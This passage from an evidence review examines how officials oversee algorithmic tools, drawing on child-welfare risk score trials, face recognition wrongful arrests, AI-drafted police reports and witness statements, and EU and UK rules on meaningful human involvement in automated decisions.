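The studies also used different tools and measured different outcomes. Angelova and colleagues counted missed court dates as failures, while the main Wisconsin results cover only new arrests. The Wisconsin trial tested only one judge, who may resemble the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm in the other city.

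### Child welfare teams with and without a score

Douglas County introduced its screening tool in a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report that the score slightly shortened team discussions and changed investigation rates somewhat. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who evaluated the trial, could not tell whether children were better off, partly because of the pandemic. The comparison was also less clear because the trial randomised teams by day, so a family could be reported once to a team with the score and again to a team without it.

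Grimon and Mills avoided this in their own trial, in another Colorado county, by randomising households, which kept their assignment if someone reported them again. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children and about 170 workers, in teams of around five. The tool was much like Douglas County's. Workers did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

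Grimon and Mills then followed the children through Colorado's hospital records. This is a better test than later removals, because the agency does not decide who goes to hospital. Children in the control group had an average of 0.166 injury admissions each. The average was 0.034 lower in the group with the tool, a difference of 21%. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), with a plausible range from 43% lower to 2% higher. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them.

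For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, the score happened to be temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up. These children's outcomes resembled those of the control group, which supports the trial's result.

The evidence on inequality is weaker. The gaps in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer children all shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Earlier drafts of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a software command. The tool also seemed to stop teams from investigating low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

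### Better results without following the score

The teams in this trial did not investigate more families overall or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. Anyone checking only whether decisions matched the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect, a conclusion the Douglas County transcripts seemed to support.

Grimon and Mills argue that the teams instead got better at choosing among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than equivalent children in the control group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Investigators also found injuries on more of the children they visited, up five percentage points from a base of 6%. Siblings and custody came up more often in meeting notes, as did words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Perhaps the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's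 history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The improvement occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes.

This explanation holds only if the investigations prevented substantial harm. Teams investigated about 30% of children. Randomisation made the two trial groups equal to begin with, so if potential harm fell by 0.06 standard deviations among the 70% they did not investigate, it must have risen by about 0.14 among the 30% they did (0.06 × 0.7 / 0.3). For harm to fall overall by 0.05, investigations would have had to prevent all of that extra harm and a little more. They may have done so, since an investigation can lead to services or removal, but the estimates are too rough to confirm it.

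When the teams saw the score may also have mattered. They saw it after hearing the allegation read out but before deciding, whereas the Douglas County teams in the transcripts had already decided when they saw it.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the tool's favour, that no child would have been worse off without the investigation that workers had ordered. Workers with the tool still did slightly better than this generous estimate of the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them.

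A rule requiring investigations for the highest scores might have helped before the tool arrived. Children in the control group who would have scored 20 but were not investigated later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Among similar children in the group with the tool, harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Workers with the score seem to have found many of the endangered children without a rule, although this comparison is also imprecise (p = 0.07).

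In a newer trial, officials did act on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With the score, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened. The fall in reports may mean that children were safer, but children in foster care also have less contact with the people whose behaviour led to the earlier reports.

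The results from these two counties may not hold elsewhere. A county that volunteers for a trial, trains its staff and has researchers watching may use a tool better than most. Eiermann (2024) compared places that did and did not adopt such tools, using records of more than a million investigations in 121 American counties. Adoption did not make later confirmed maltreatment less likely, and its effects varied between counties. However, the study was not randomised, and confirmed maltreatment, unlike hospital visits, depends on the agency's own judgement.

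### An effect that faded

A trial of about a year may miss what happens once a tool becomes routine. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. Because of a technical fault, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which the researchers treated as a natural experiment.

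They found that teams with the tool investigated fewer lower-risk families but no more high-risk ones. In the most detailed model, using the tool was associated with an investigation rate about nine percentage points lower for reports in the low and medium risk bands, and with much smaller changes in the other bands. Teams also sent some lower-risk families to a less formal assessment. The effects were concentrated in the early months, even though teams used the tool more over time.

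This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but the two sessions received somewhat different kinds of report. Comparing the gap before and after the launch would show how much of it the tool caused. The paper's abstract describes such a comparison, but Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made it impossible. Their figures on repeat reports also conflict. In one analysis, children were about three percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years if the team had used the tool, while in another they were five percentage points more likely.

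The effect may have faded because workers started looking up the score out of habit and deciding as before, which would be decoupling. Or they may have learned what the score tended to show and applied it without looking. Staff signed up for meetings to suit their own schedules, so a worker could learn from the tool one morning and apply the lesson on a later afternoon. The difference between mornings and afternoons would then shrink even if the tool was still influencing decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that workers could have learned so much from occasional meetings, but they cannot rule it out with their data.

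A similar decline appeared among judges in Kentucky and Virginia. In the Colorado hospital trial, by contrast, the benefits were about the same in each of the first three quarters of the sample. The last quarter showed no benefit, but researchers could follow those children only briefly.

### Replacing the manager in Peru

The American trials could not leave decisions to the tool alone, partly for legal reasons. An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency came closer to doing so, because the decision was an internal one about which legal analyst should work on which case. Managers normally made these assignments, but in 2023 the agency tried an algorithm that maximised the expected number of completed cases, given each analyst's capacity and each case's complexity and deadline.

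In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report a trial with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Analysts were randomly split into two groups, with managers choosing the cases for 39 of them and an algorithm choosing for the other 56. By the end of the year, analysts had completed 44% of the manager-assigned cases and 38% of the algorithm-assigned ones. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, the researchers estimated that the algorithm lowered the completion rate by five percentage points, though the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Fines and appeals did not differ noticeably between the groups, so the managers' analysts do not seem to have finished more cases by doing worse work.

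Managers apparently had information that the algorithm lacked. In their group, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case, compared with three points in the algorithm's group. Most of the lost productivity was in complex cases, as one would expect if the algorithm assigned difficult work to people who were not ready for it. The agency had just hired dozens of temporary analysts, and their supervisors would have learned who wrote well or worked reliably under pressure, information that no database recorded.

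The experiment may exaggerate the managers' advantage. They had to find cases for fewer analysts than usual, so they could give each assignment more thought. The algorithm also had to spread work evenly, while the managers did not. A better algorithm might have used the agency's records of analysts' experience.

The same experiment tested a gentler form of automation, in which analysts saw the algorithm's suggested dates for finishing each stage of a random selection of cases. These dates raised timely completion by about four percentage points, mainly among analysts whose managers had chosen their cases. Giving people information therefore helped a little, although having software take over a decision probably did some harm.

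### Experiments with invented decisions

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked more than 500 online workers to read short profiles of real defendants and estimate the chance that each would miss court or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. Those who saw it predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone. They could not reliably judge the score's accuracy or their own. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

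On average, these participants would have predicted better by copying the tool, so they did not rely on it too much. Their mistake was failing to recognise which scores needed correcting, as Angelova and colleagues also found with most bail judges.

In a 2021 experiment, Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay participants for predictions and for decisions about whether to release defendants before trial or approve government loans. Seeing a score made participants' predictions more accurate but changed how much they cared about risk. This shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% in the bail task and reduced the aid that participants granted by 8.3% in the loan task. A score can therefore change how people weigh risk against other goals, even when they understand it perfectly.

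Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested deference and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, described in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that cast doubt on it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

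In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, gave the same result, but people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no preference for the algorithm or for advice that matched a stereotype. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

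Their test of deference compares trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so people who accepted bad advice equally readily from both would show no automation bias on it.

In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova let 292 online participants base a prediction on a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust the recommendation, rather than having to accept it as it stood, made them seven percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations.

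This is close to the opposite of the assumption that people will catch an algorithm's errors. The arrangement made people more comfortable with the algorithm, but they then chose the wrong recommendations to correct. However, these participants had no training in the task and no case file to consult, so they had little basis for spotting a bad recommendation.

*'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers considered recommendations from an AI system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. The Douglas County teams reacted to their scores in much the same way.

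### Why laboratories and agencies seem to disagree

Experiments often seem to show that people rely too heavily on algorithms, while fieldwork seems to show that officials take little notice of them. The contrast is partly real, but Green and Chen's participants would have done better to rely on the score more, and the Northampton supervisors acted on high scores. Several differences between the settings could still make laboratory participants look more compliant.

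One is how much people know apart from the tool's output. Suppose a person combines their own estimate with the tool's, and the errors in the two are unrelated. The most accurate combination gives the tool a weight of:

w = person's error / (person's error + tool's error)

If an online worker's average squared error is nine times the tool's, the tool should get 90% of the weight. If an experienced official with a full case file has the same average squared error as the tool, it should get only 50%. An online worker who gave the tool 70% would therefore rely on it too little, while an official who did so would rely on it too much. Some of the apparent disregard for tools in agencies may be a reasonable response to having better information, although the bail records show that many officials overestimate how much better it is.

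Researchers also measure different things in the two settings. In many experiments, participants type in a probability, so even a slight influence is visible, whereas officials usually make a yes-or-no decision. If a score raises a participant's estimate from 20% to 26%, the researchers will record the change. The same change in the estimate of a judge who imposes bail only above 30% would not alter the decision, so it would not appear in the court record. The tool would seem weaker in court even if it affected both people's thinking equally.

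Another difference is that laboratory participants usually have to predict the same thing as the tool, while child welfare workers have to apply a legal standard. In the Colorado trial, the law required workers to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family's score was 1. It did not allow them to investigate a family with a score of 20 if the new report described nothing that counted as abuse or neglect. A worker who follows the law in both cases will appear to disregard the tool.

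Officials also face the consequences of their decisions, while online participants risk at most a small bonus. Fear of bad publicity, or of leaving a colleague without help, as in the Philadelphia trial, can lead officials to depart from a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

Duration may also matter, because an experiment often ends within an hour, while the tool is still new to participants. If the decline that Haim and Vaithianathan observed is real, an experiment would capture something like the first weeks of a tool's use and miss what came later. Child welfare workers also decide in teams, where one sceptic can question a score aloud, while most laboratory participants work alone.

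The experiments with Dutch civil servants and police officers suggest that who takes part also matters, since neither group simply deferred to the algorithm even though the cases were invented. To separate the effect of the person from that of the setting, researchers would have to study the same officials using the same tool, first in a laboratory task and then on real cases.

The agency trials also cannot show whether officials would have missed the most inaccurate scores, as Sele and Chugunova's participants did in the laboratory, because none of the trials deliberately gave officials wrong scores.

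## Case reports on face recognition and AI-written text

Case reports start with a wrong output, which is where the agency trials stopped, and trace how it got past the people who were supposed to check it. Many recent reports involve tools that give no score. Face recognition software suggests who a person is, and language models write reports, statements and summaries that other officials rely on.

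Face recognition and AI-written text can leave officials with less independent evidence for checking the software's output. A call worker can compare a risk score with the family's file, as in Allegheny County, where staff could still find history that their software had lost. When a face match gives a detective a suspect, the detective gathers evidence about that person, so the evidence is not independent of the software. An official who reads an AI-written summary instead of the file has nothing to compare the summary with.

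### From a photograph to a suspect

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. In a search, it compares one photograph with every face in a database and returns the closest. The larger the database, the more strangers will resemble the person in the photograph. If the software wrongly matched one stranger in a million, a search of 100 million people would produce about 100 false matches and, if the offender is in the database, at most one true match.

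Police are supposed to treat a face recognition match as a lead. The Biggish quotes Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as saying that every manufacturer, and every police department with a policy, makes clear that the technology cannot positively identify anyone.

Following up the lead doesn't always help, because some kinds of evidence also depend on looks. Suppose a detective shows a witness six photographs, including the suspect's. The witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, so a pick is seven times as likely if the suspect is guilty. But if the software chose the suspect for looking like the offender, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 50% of the time, making a pick only 1.4 times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If the detective began with even odds of guilt, the pick should raise the probability to 88% in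 the first case (7/8) and only 58% in the second (1.4/2.4).

### How Angela Lipps spent five months in jail

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she said she had never visited. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later explained what had gone wrong (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

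Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case. They ran a photograph from a fake identity card through their own face recognition software, which A&E (2026) identifies as Clearview AI, a search tool with billions of pictures. The software suggested Lipps. West Fargo police passed this on to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photographs of the suspect.

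A more accurate match would not have solved the problem because, as Zibolski pointed out, someone who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. A detective who saw a strong likeness between Lipps and the picture on the card would have felt reassured but learned nothing about who had committed the fraud.

Particle.news' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman’s Wrongful Jailing* describes several later checks. Together with Zibolski's account, it shows how many people could have stopped the case:

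| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Searching the surveillance photographs in the state database | Zibolski said Fargo should have done this from the beginning, but it did so only in March 2026 |
| Finding evidence beyond the match | Zibolski said detectives took further steps, while Lipps's lawyers said they had not made "basic investigative efforts" |
| Review by the prosecutor | The State's Attorney reviewed the case, and it went ahead |
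| Approval by a judge | A judge approved Lipps's extradition to North Dakota |
| Questioning the suspect after the arrest | Fargo police said they learned only on December 5 that Lipps was in custody |

The prosecutor and the judge were further from the evidence than the detectives. If the papers they saw repeated the detectives' assumption about the surveillance photographs, neither had an easy way to discover the mistake.

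Lipps's lawyer produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, according to The Blaze. Prosecutors dropped the charges on December 23, and she left jail the next day, The Jerusalem Post reports, 163 days after her arrest. Lipps has since sued, alleging that police used the match as probable cause without corroborating it, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

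West Fargo police had the same match but did not charge her. They told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone. They may not have recognised the match as false, since they had shared it with Fargo. Requiring other evidence can protect an innocent person even when no officer can tell that the software is wrong.

### Why a list of wrongful arrests gives no error rate

The ACLU lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed face matches, in cities including Detroit, Reno, Phoenix and New York. In one case, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for ten hours. A judge later dismissed her lawsuit, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

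When the ACLU sued in 2021 over an earlier Detroit arrest, supporters of the technology called it an isolated mistake. The list of wrongful arrests is good evidence against that claim, because it shows the same kind of failure in many police departments, but it can't show how often detectives fail to catch a false match. Suppose there have been 14 wrongful arrests. Detectives would have caught 86% of the errors if the software had pointed them to 100 innocent people, and 99.86% if it had pointed them to 10,000. The public would hear of the same 14 people in both cases, because discarded false matches rarely make the news.

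The list probably also leaves out some wrongful arrests. Lipps had bank records and a lawyer to present them, but someone who paid in cash that week, or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, might never appear on the list.

### Officers who judge live alerts

For a 2019 report on London's Metropolitan Police, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched six trials of live face recognition from beside the officers, which let them count some of the errors the officers caught. Cameras scanned passers-by, and the software alerted officers when a face resembled someone on a watchlist. Officers then had to decide quickly whether to stop the person.

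The software produced 42 alerts for them to judge. They rejected 16 and believed 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the software had misidentified 14 of them and correctly identified eight.

Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whom officers let go. If all 16 alerts were false, officers caught 16 of 30 known false alerts, or just over half. If some were true, officers caught fewer and also let wanted people go. The software is several years old, so its false alerts are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The more lasting finding is that identity checks caught 14 errors that officers had missed by eye, although police had to stop an innocent person each time.

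### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets US immigration agents photograph a person's face and search for it in government databases. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a leaked email in which ICE told officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". In those cases, officers have no file to check the result against. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that ICE has told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate.

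404 Media describes a 2025 case in Oregon in which the app gave two different names for a detained woman, both wrong. According to The Biggish, an agent scanned her twice while she was in handcuffs, moved her head between the photographs, and later testified that he "didn't know" which result was correct.

The second scan was a useful check because it gave a different name for the same woman, so at least one of the names was wrong. The Biggish reports that agents detained her anyway, because she spoke Spanish, was with people they suspected of being noncitizens and had a "possible match". An official can therefore notice an error without correcting its effect. It is hard to tell how much the app contributed to her detention, since she was already in handcuffs and the agents had other grounds for holding her.

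Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) say in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that ICE's facial recognition app played an integral role in an enforcement campaign in Minnesota that led to about 4,000 arrests. That total does not show how many arrests began with a scan, or how many scans were wrong. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give a face-scanning app that verifies immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies, so the number of users may grow. Froude (2026) writes in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, cites human review as a reason not to class several of its AI tools as high-impact.

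### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. EFF, a digital rights group, explains that the software uses a version of ChatGPT and works only from what people said, not from the video. It puts placeholders in square brackets where the officer might add observations, but the officer can delete them. The officer then signs a statement that they have reviewed and corrected the draft, and pastes the text into the report.

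The first draft disappears when the officer closes the window, so an auditor cannot see what the officer corrected. Virginia's pretrial forms had a similar problem because they showed an officer's final answers but not the reasons for changing them. Some police chiefs did not know which reports the software had drafted, according to Policing Insight. A California law from October 2025 requires a label on these reports and a record of who used the software.

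Since nobody can count police officers' edits from these records, the best figures come from other work. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), computer security analysts used AI drafts to close 108 incident reports. They used 35 drafts word for word, wrote ten reports from scratch, and generally either kept a draft nearly whole or discarded it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people testing AI systems submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unedited. One admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it". Like low override rates, these figures do not show how carefully anyone checked the drafts.

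Axon advertised that Draft One would cut report-writing time by 82%. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no time saved. Matthew Barter, a member of that department who worked on the trial, told Proof News in *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that officers probably spent any time saved verifying and correcting drafts, and still had to enter data the software could not handle. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the product after three months for a similar reason.

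The criminologist Ian Adams says in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half the officers in the New Hampshire trial nevertheless believed the tool had saved them time. This casts doubt on favourable surveys of users. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), for example, the developers of another tool report that officers said it saved them 21.93 minutes per report, about 42% of the usual time. Those officers may be right, but their estimates alone cannot show that the tool saves time.

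If Barter's explanation is correct, the lack of time savings is partly good news, because it means officers were checking the drafts. A tool that saved 82% of the time on a half-hour task would leave about five minutes for reading and correcting.

Adams also worries that officers who review a draft, rather than recall the event to write the report themselves, may remember less of it a year later in court. The officer's memory is also the main check on a draft, especially for anything that happened silently. Newer models may write better drafts than those of 2024, but a model that receives only audio cannot report a gesture or a smell.

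### Which errors officers and supervisors catch

Police in Heber City, Utah, found a report in which an officer had turned into a frog. Axon's Draft One had picked up dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, according to Particle.news' *Utah Police Press On With AI Report Trials After 'Frog' Gaffe*. Officers in an Indiana town complained about Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in forms. In emails quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, they noted wrong names and number plates. One said that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes.

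These officers caught errors, as human oversight requires. The frog was obviously wrong even without the footage, and an officer can check a number plate against the video. It may be harder to notice that a draft attributes a threat to the wrong brother, or omits that a suspect was shaking, because the text can still read well.

Supervisors are in a weaker position because they usually were not at the scene. In a blind experiment, Adams et al. gave 80 reports from the earlier randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for almost 22 years on average. According to the ACLU, Draft One had drafted 20 of the reports. The supervisors could not tell which ones. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038), but approved about 22% of each kind.

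The supervisors were strict and would have sent back nearly four in five reports. Although they gave AI-assisted reports lower ratings, including for completeness, they approved them at the same rate as other reports. The lower completeness ratings fit a tool that works only from a transcript.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because the supervisors gave ratings and did not count mistakes against the footage. Accuracy was also one of six qualities they rated, and with six chances to find a difference, a p-value of 0.038 is not very strong evidence. All six differences went against the AI-assisted reports, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because a supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several qualities.

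### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

The most detailed account of officers correcting AI-written text is *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025). It examines the first version of ADA, a tool that Hertfordshire police in England used to draft witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. After the call, ADA produced a draft from the transcript, the officer corrected it, and the victim read and signed the final version.

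Officers caught various errors. One transcript included the name of an Indian politician, "Akhilesh Yadav", which the witness had not said. ADA replaced swear words with asterisks, although a statement should quote an offender exactly. It also used the word "insidious", which an officer knew the victim had not said. A defence lawyer could use that error to suggest that the statement was not the victim's own account.

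Officers also had to delete references to irrelevant people and put events back in order. ADA included everyone the victim mentioned, even people unconnected to the offence, such as a new partner. It did not capture visible injuries such as bruises, so officers had to mention them aloud or add them afterwards.

The officers could make these corrections because they had just conducted the interview, and the victim provided a second check. Officers who had used ADA were confident that these checks would prevent any misrepresentation. Colleagues further from the work were less sure, and one warned that it becomes "very easy to stop doing that human check" once people rely on a tool. The research interviews show which errors officers remembered catching, but not how many they and the victims missed.

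Some errors may also arise during the interview, before there is a draft to correct. An officer who writes a statement during the interview notices gaps and can ask about them. ADA produced nothing until the interview was over, and one officer asked whether people would still "ask the right questions". But others found that not having to type left them free to listen and think of better questions.

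Extra checking offset some of the time saved. The ACLU quotes Adams's summary of the study, which gives an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird were more cautious because ADA had handled too few incidents to support firm conclusions about time saved in writing. They expected the second version to work better.

### Social work notes and safeguarding summaries

Social workers have begun to use similar software for case notes. Staff at a family service centre in Singapore have used AI to record and transcribe sessions since April 2025, and Berita Harian's *Pekerja sosial PPIS jimat masa guna AI catat nota sesi kaunseling* (2026) reports that this saves them time. The British government's *Tool library* lists a product called Magic Notes as live in Welsh social care. Neither fact shows whether the notes are accurate.

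A social worker who was at the session can correct an AI-written note from memory, as the Hertfordshire officers did, but a colleague who takes over the case a year later has no memory of the session and will treat the note as part of the record. If Allegheny's files had consisted of such notes, and the software had left the same events out of both the notes and the score, call workers would have been much less likely to discover what was missing.

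Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) uses AI one step later, to summarise evidence that other people have written. The DBS keeps lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, and employers must refer certain staff to it. In October 2026 it published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length.

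The tool summarizes the documents in each referral that arrives through the online portal and cites them in the summary, which is available when a caseworker first opens the case. According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. About 16 of them handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four each per day, so they have far more time per case than a pretrial judge.

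According to the record, caseworkers may rely too heavily on the summaries. The remedies it lists include training, mandatory review of the source documents and quality checks by managers. Automated checks also test whether each statement in a summary follows from the passages the software retrieved. Illingworth points out that these checks would not detect a page that the software never retrieved. Caseworkers can check for false statements by clicking on the citations, but they can't find omissions that way.

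Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) makes the related argument that safeguards on British asylum tools do not adequately prevent inaccurate information from entering decisions. The argument is a legal one, and the opinion does not count errors.

The DBS tested its tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones, but has published no accuracy figure. Even if the tool left out something important in 2% of cases, a test of 140 would find no such omission about 6% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.06). At 1,200 cases a month, a 2% rate would mean about 24 incomplete summaries, and the outcome of those cases would depend on whether caseworkers read the original documents.

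When the DBS intends to bar someone, it sends them the evidence and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can point out a false accusation. But if a caseworker closes a case because the summary left out a serious allegation, the person under suspicion has no reason to correct the mistake, and the people at risk may not know about it.

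## Oversight rules and proposals to repair them

The DBS expects its caseworkers to read the original documents even though a summary is already on their screens. Many laws on automated decisions depend on similar diligence. They let an agency use a decision aid, often with fewer safeguards, on the assumption that an official will examine each output and reject the bad ones. Evidence about how officials behave can support or undermine that assumption.

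### What European law expects of officials

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Under European regulators' guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", so an agency cannot escape the rule by having someone approve every output.

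It is hard to tell whether an official is really involved in a decision. A low override rate could mean that the official simply defers to the tool, but it is just as consistent with a careful official and a good tool. Even so, some official guidance treats constant agreement with a tool as a sign that nobody is really deciding, as Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

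The European Data Protection Supervisor regulates the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) proposes that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. An agency could then no longer cite the official's involvement as proof of safety, but someone would still have to find out how heavily staff relied on the system.

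Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the official. The left-hand column below lists what it requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to do, and the right-hand column gives examples of how officials have managed with similar tools.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What officials have done |
|---|---|
| Monitor the system and notice malfunctions | An Allegheny worker noticed a score that fell for no reason, but Douglas County staff misunderstood which records their tool used |
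| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | An Allegheny screener who said the score had never changed a recommendation then changed one because of it |
| Interpret the output correctly | A Douglas County team shrugged at a score of 8, which meant a low risk |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Polish counsellors could do this, but changed very few profiles |
| Interrupt the system | There is little evidence, because a risk score is a single output and not a continuous process |

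Article 14 requires the system's provider to make these things possible, but it cannot make an official do them. A provider could supply a clear screen and a working override button, and an official with four minutes for each case might still not have time to use them. Training helps only up to a point. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were explicitly told to verify a system's output.

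Officials also need a reason to use their powers. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

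Nobody can yet judge Article 14 by its results. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### When adding an official removes safeguards

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would lose their right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The right would remain only for decisions using "special category" data, such as health records.

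In exchange, the new Article 22C has given people four safeguards since February 5, 2026. An organisation must tell them about a solely automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influences the outcome.

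Suppose two people lose a benefit because of the same faulty score. Software alone refused the first, who can use Article 22C to contest the decision. An official refused the second after reading the file and wrongly accepting the score, so the second person does not get Article 22C's four specific protections. Other law may still help the second person, including ordinary benefit appeals and the Tameside duty named in Huq's subtitle, which requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to find the relevant information.

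The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and a minister can declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not qualify. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The reviewer then has to catch errors without hearing from the person affected, who is best placed to point them out. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. On that wording, a decision would not count as entirely automated if someone had that opportunity but did not use it.

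Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has begun to fill the gap for employers. Its *Meaningful human involvement* explains that a recruiter must give this involvement to every candidate, not just the high scorers, and that helping to design the scoring model is not enough. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, lists broader guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

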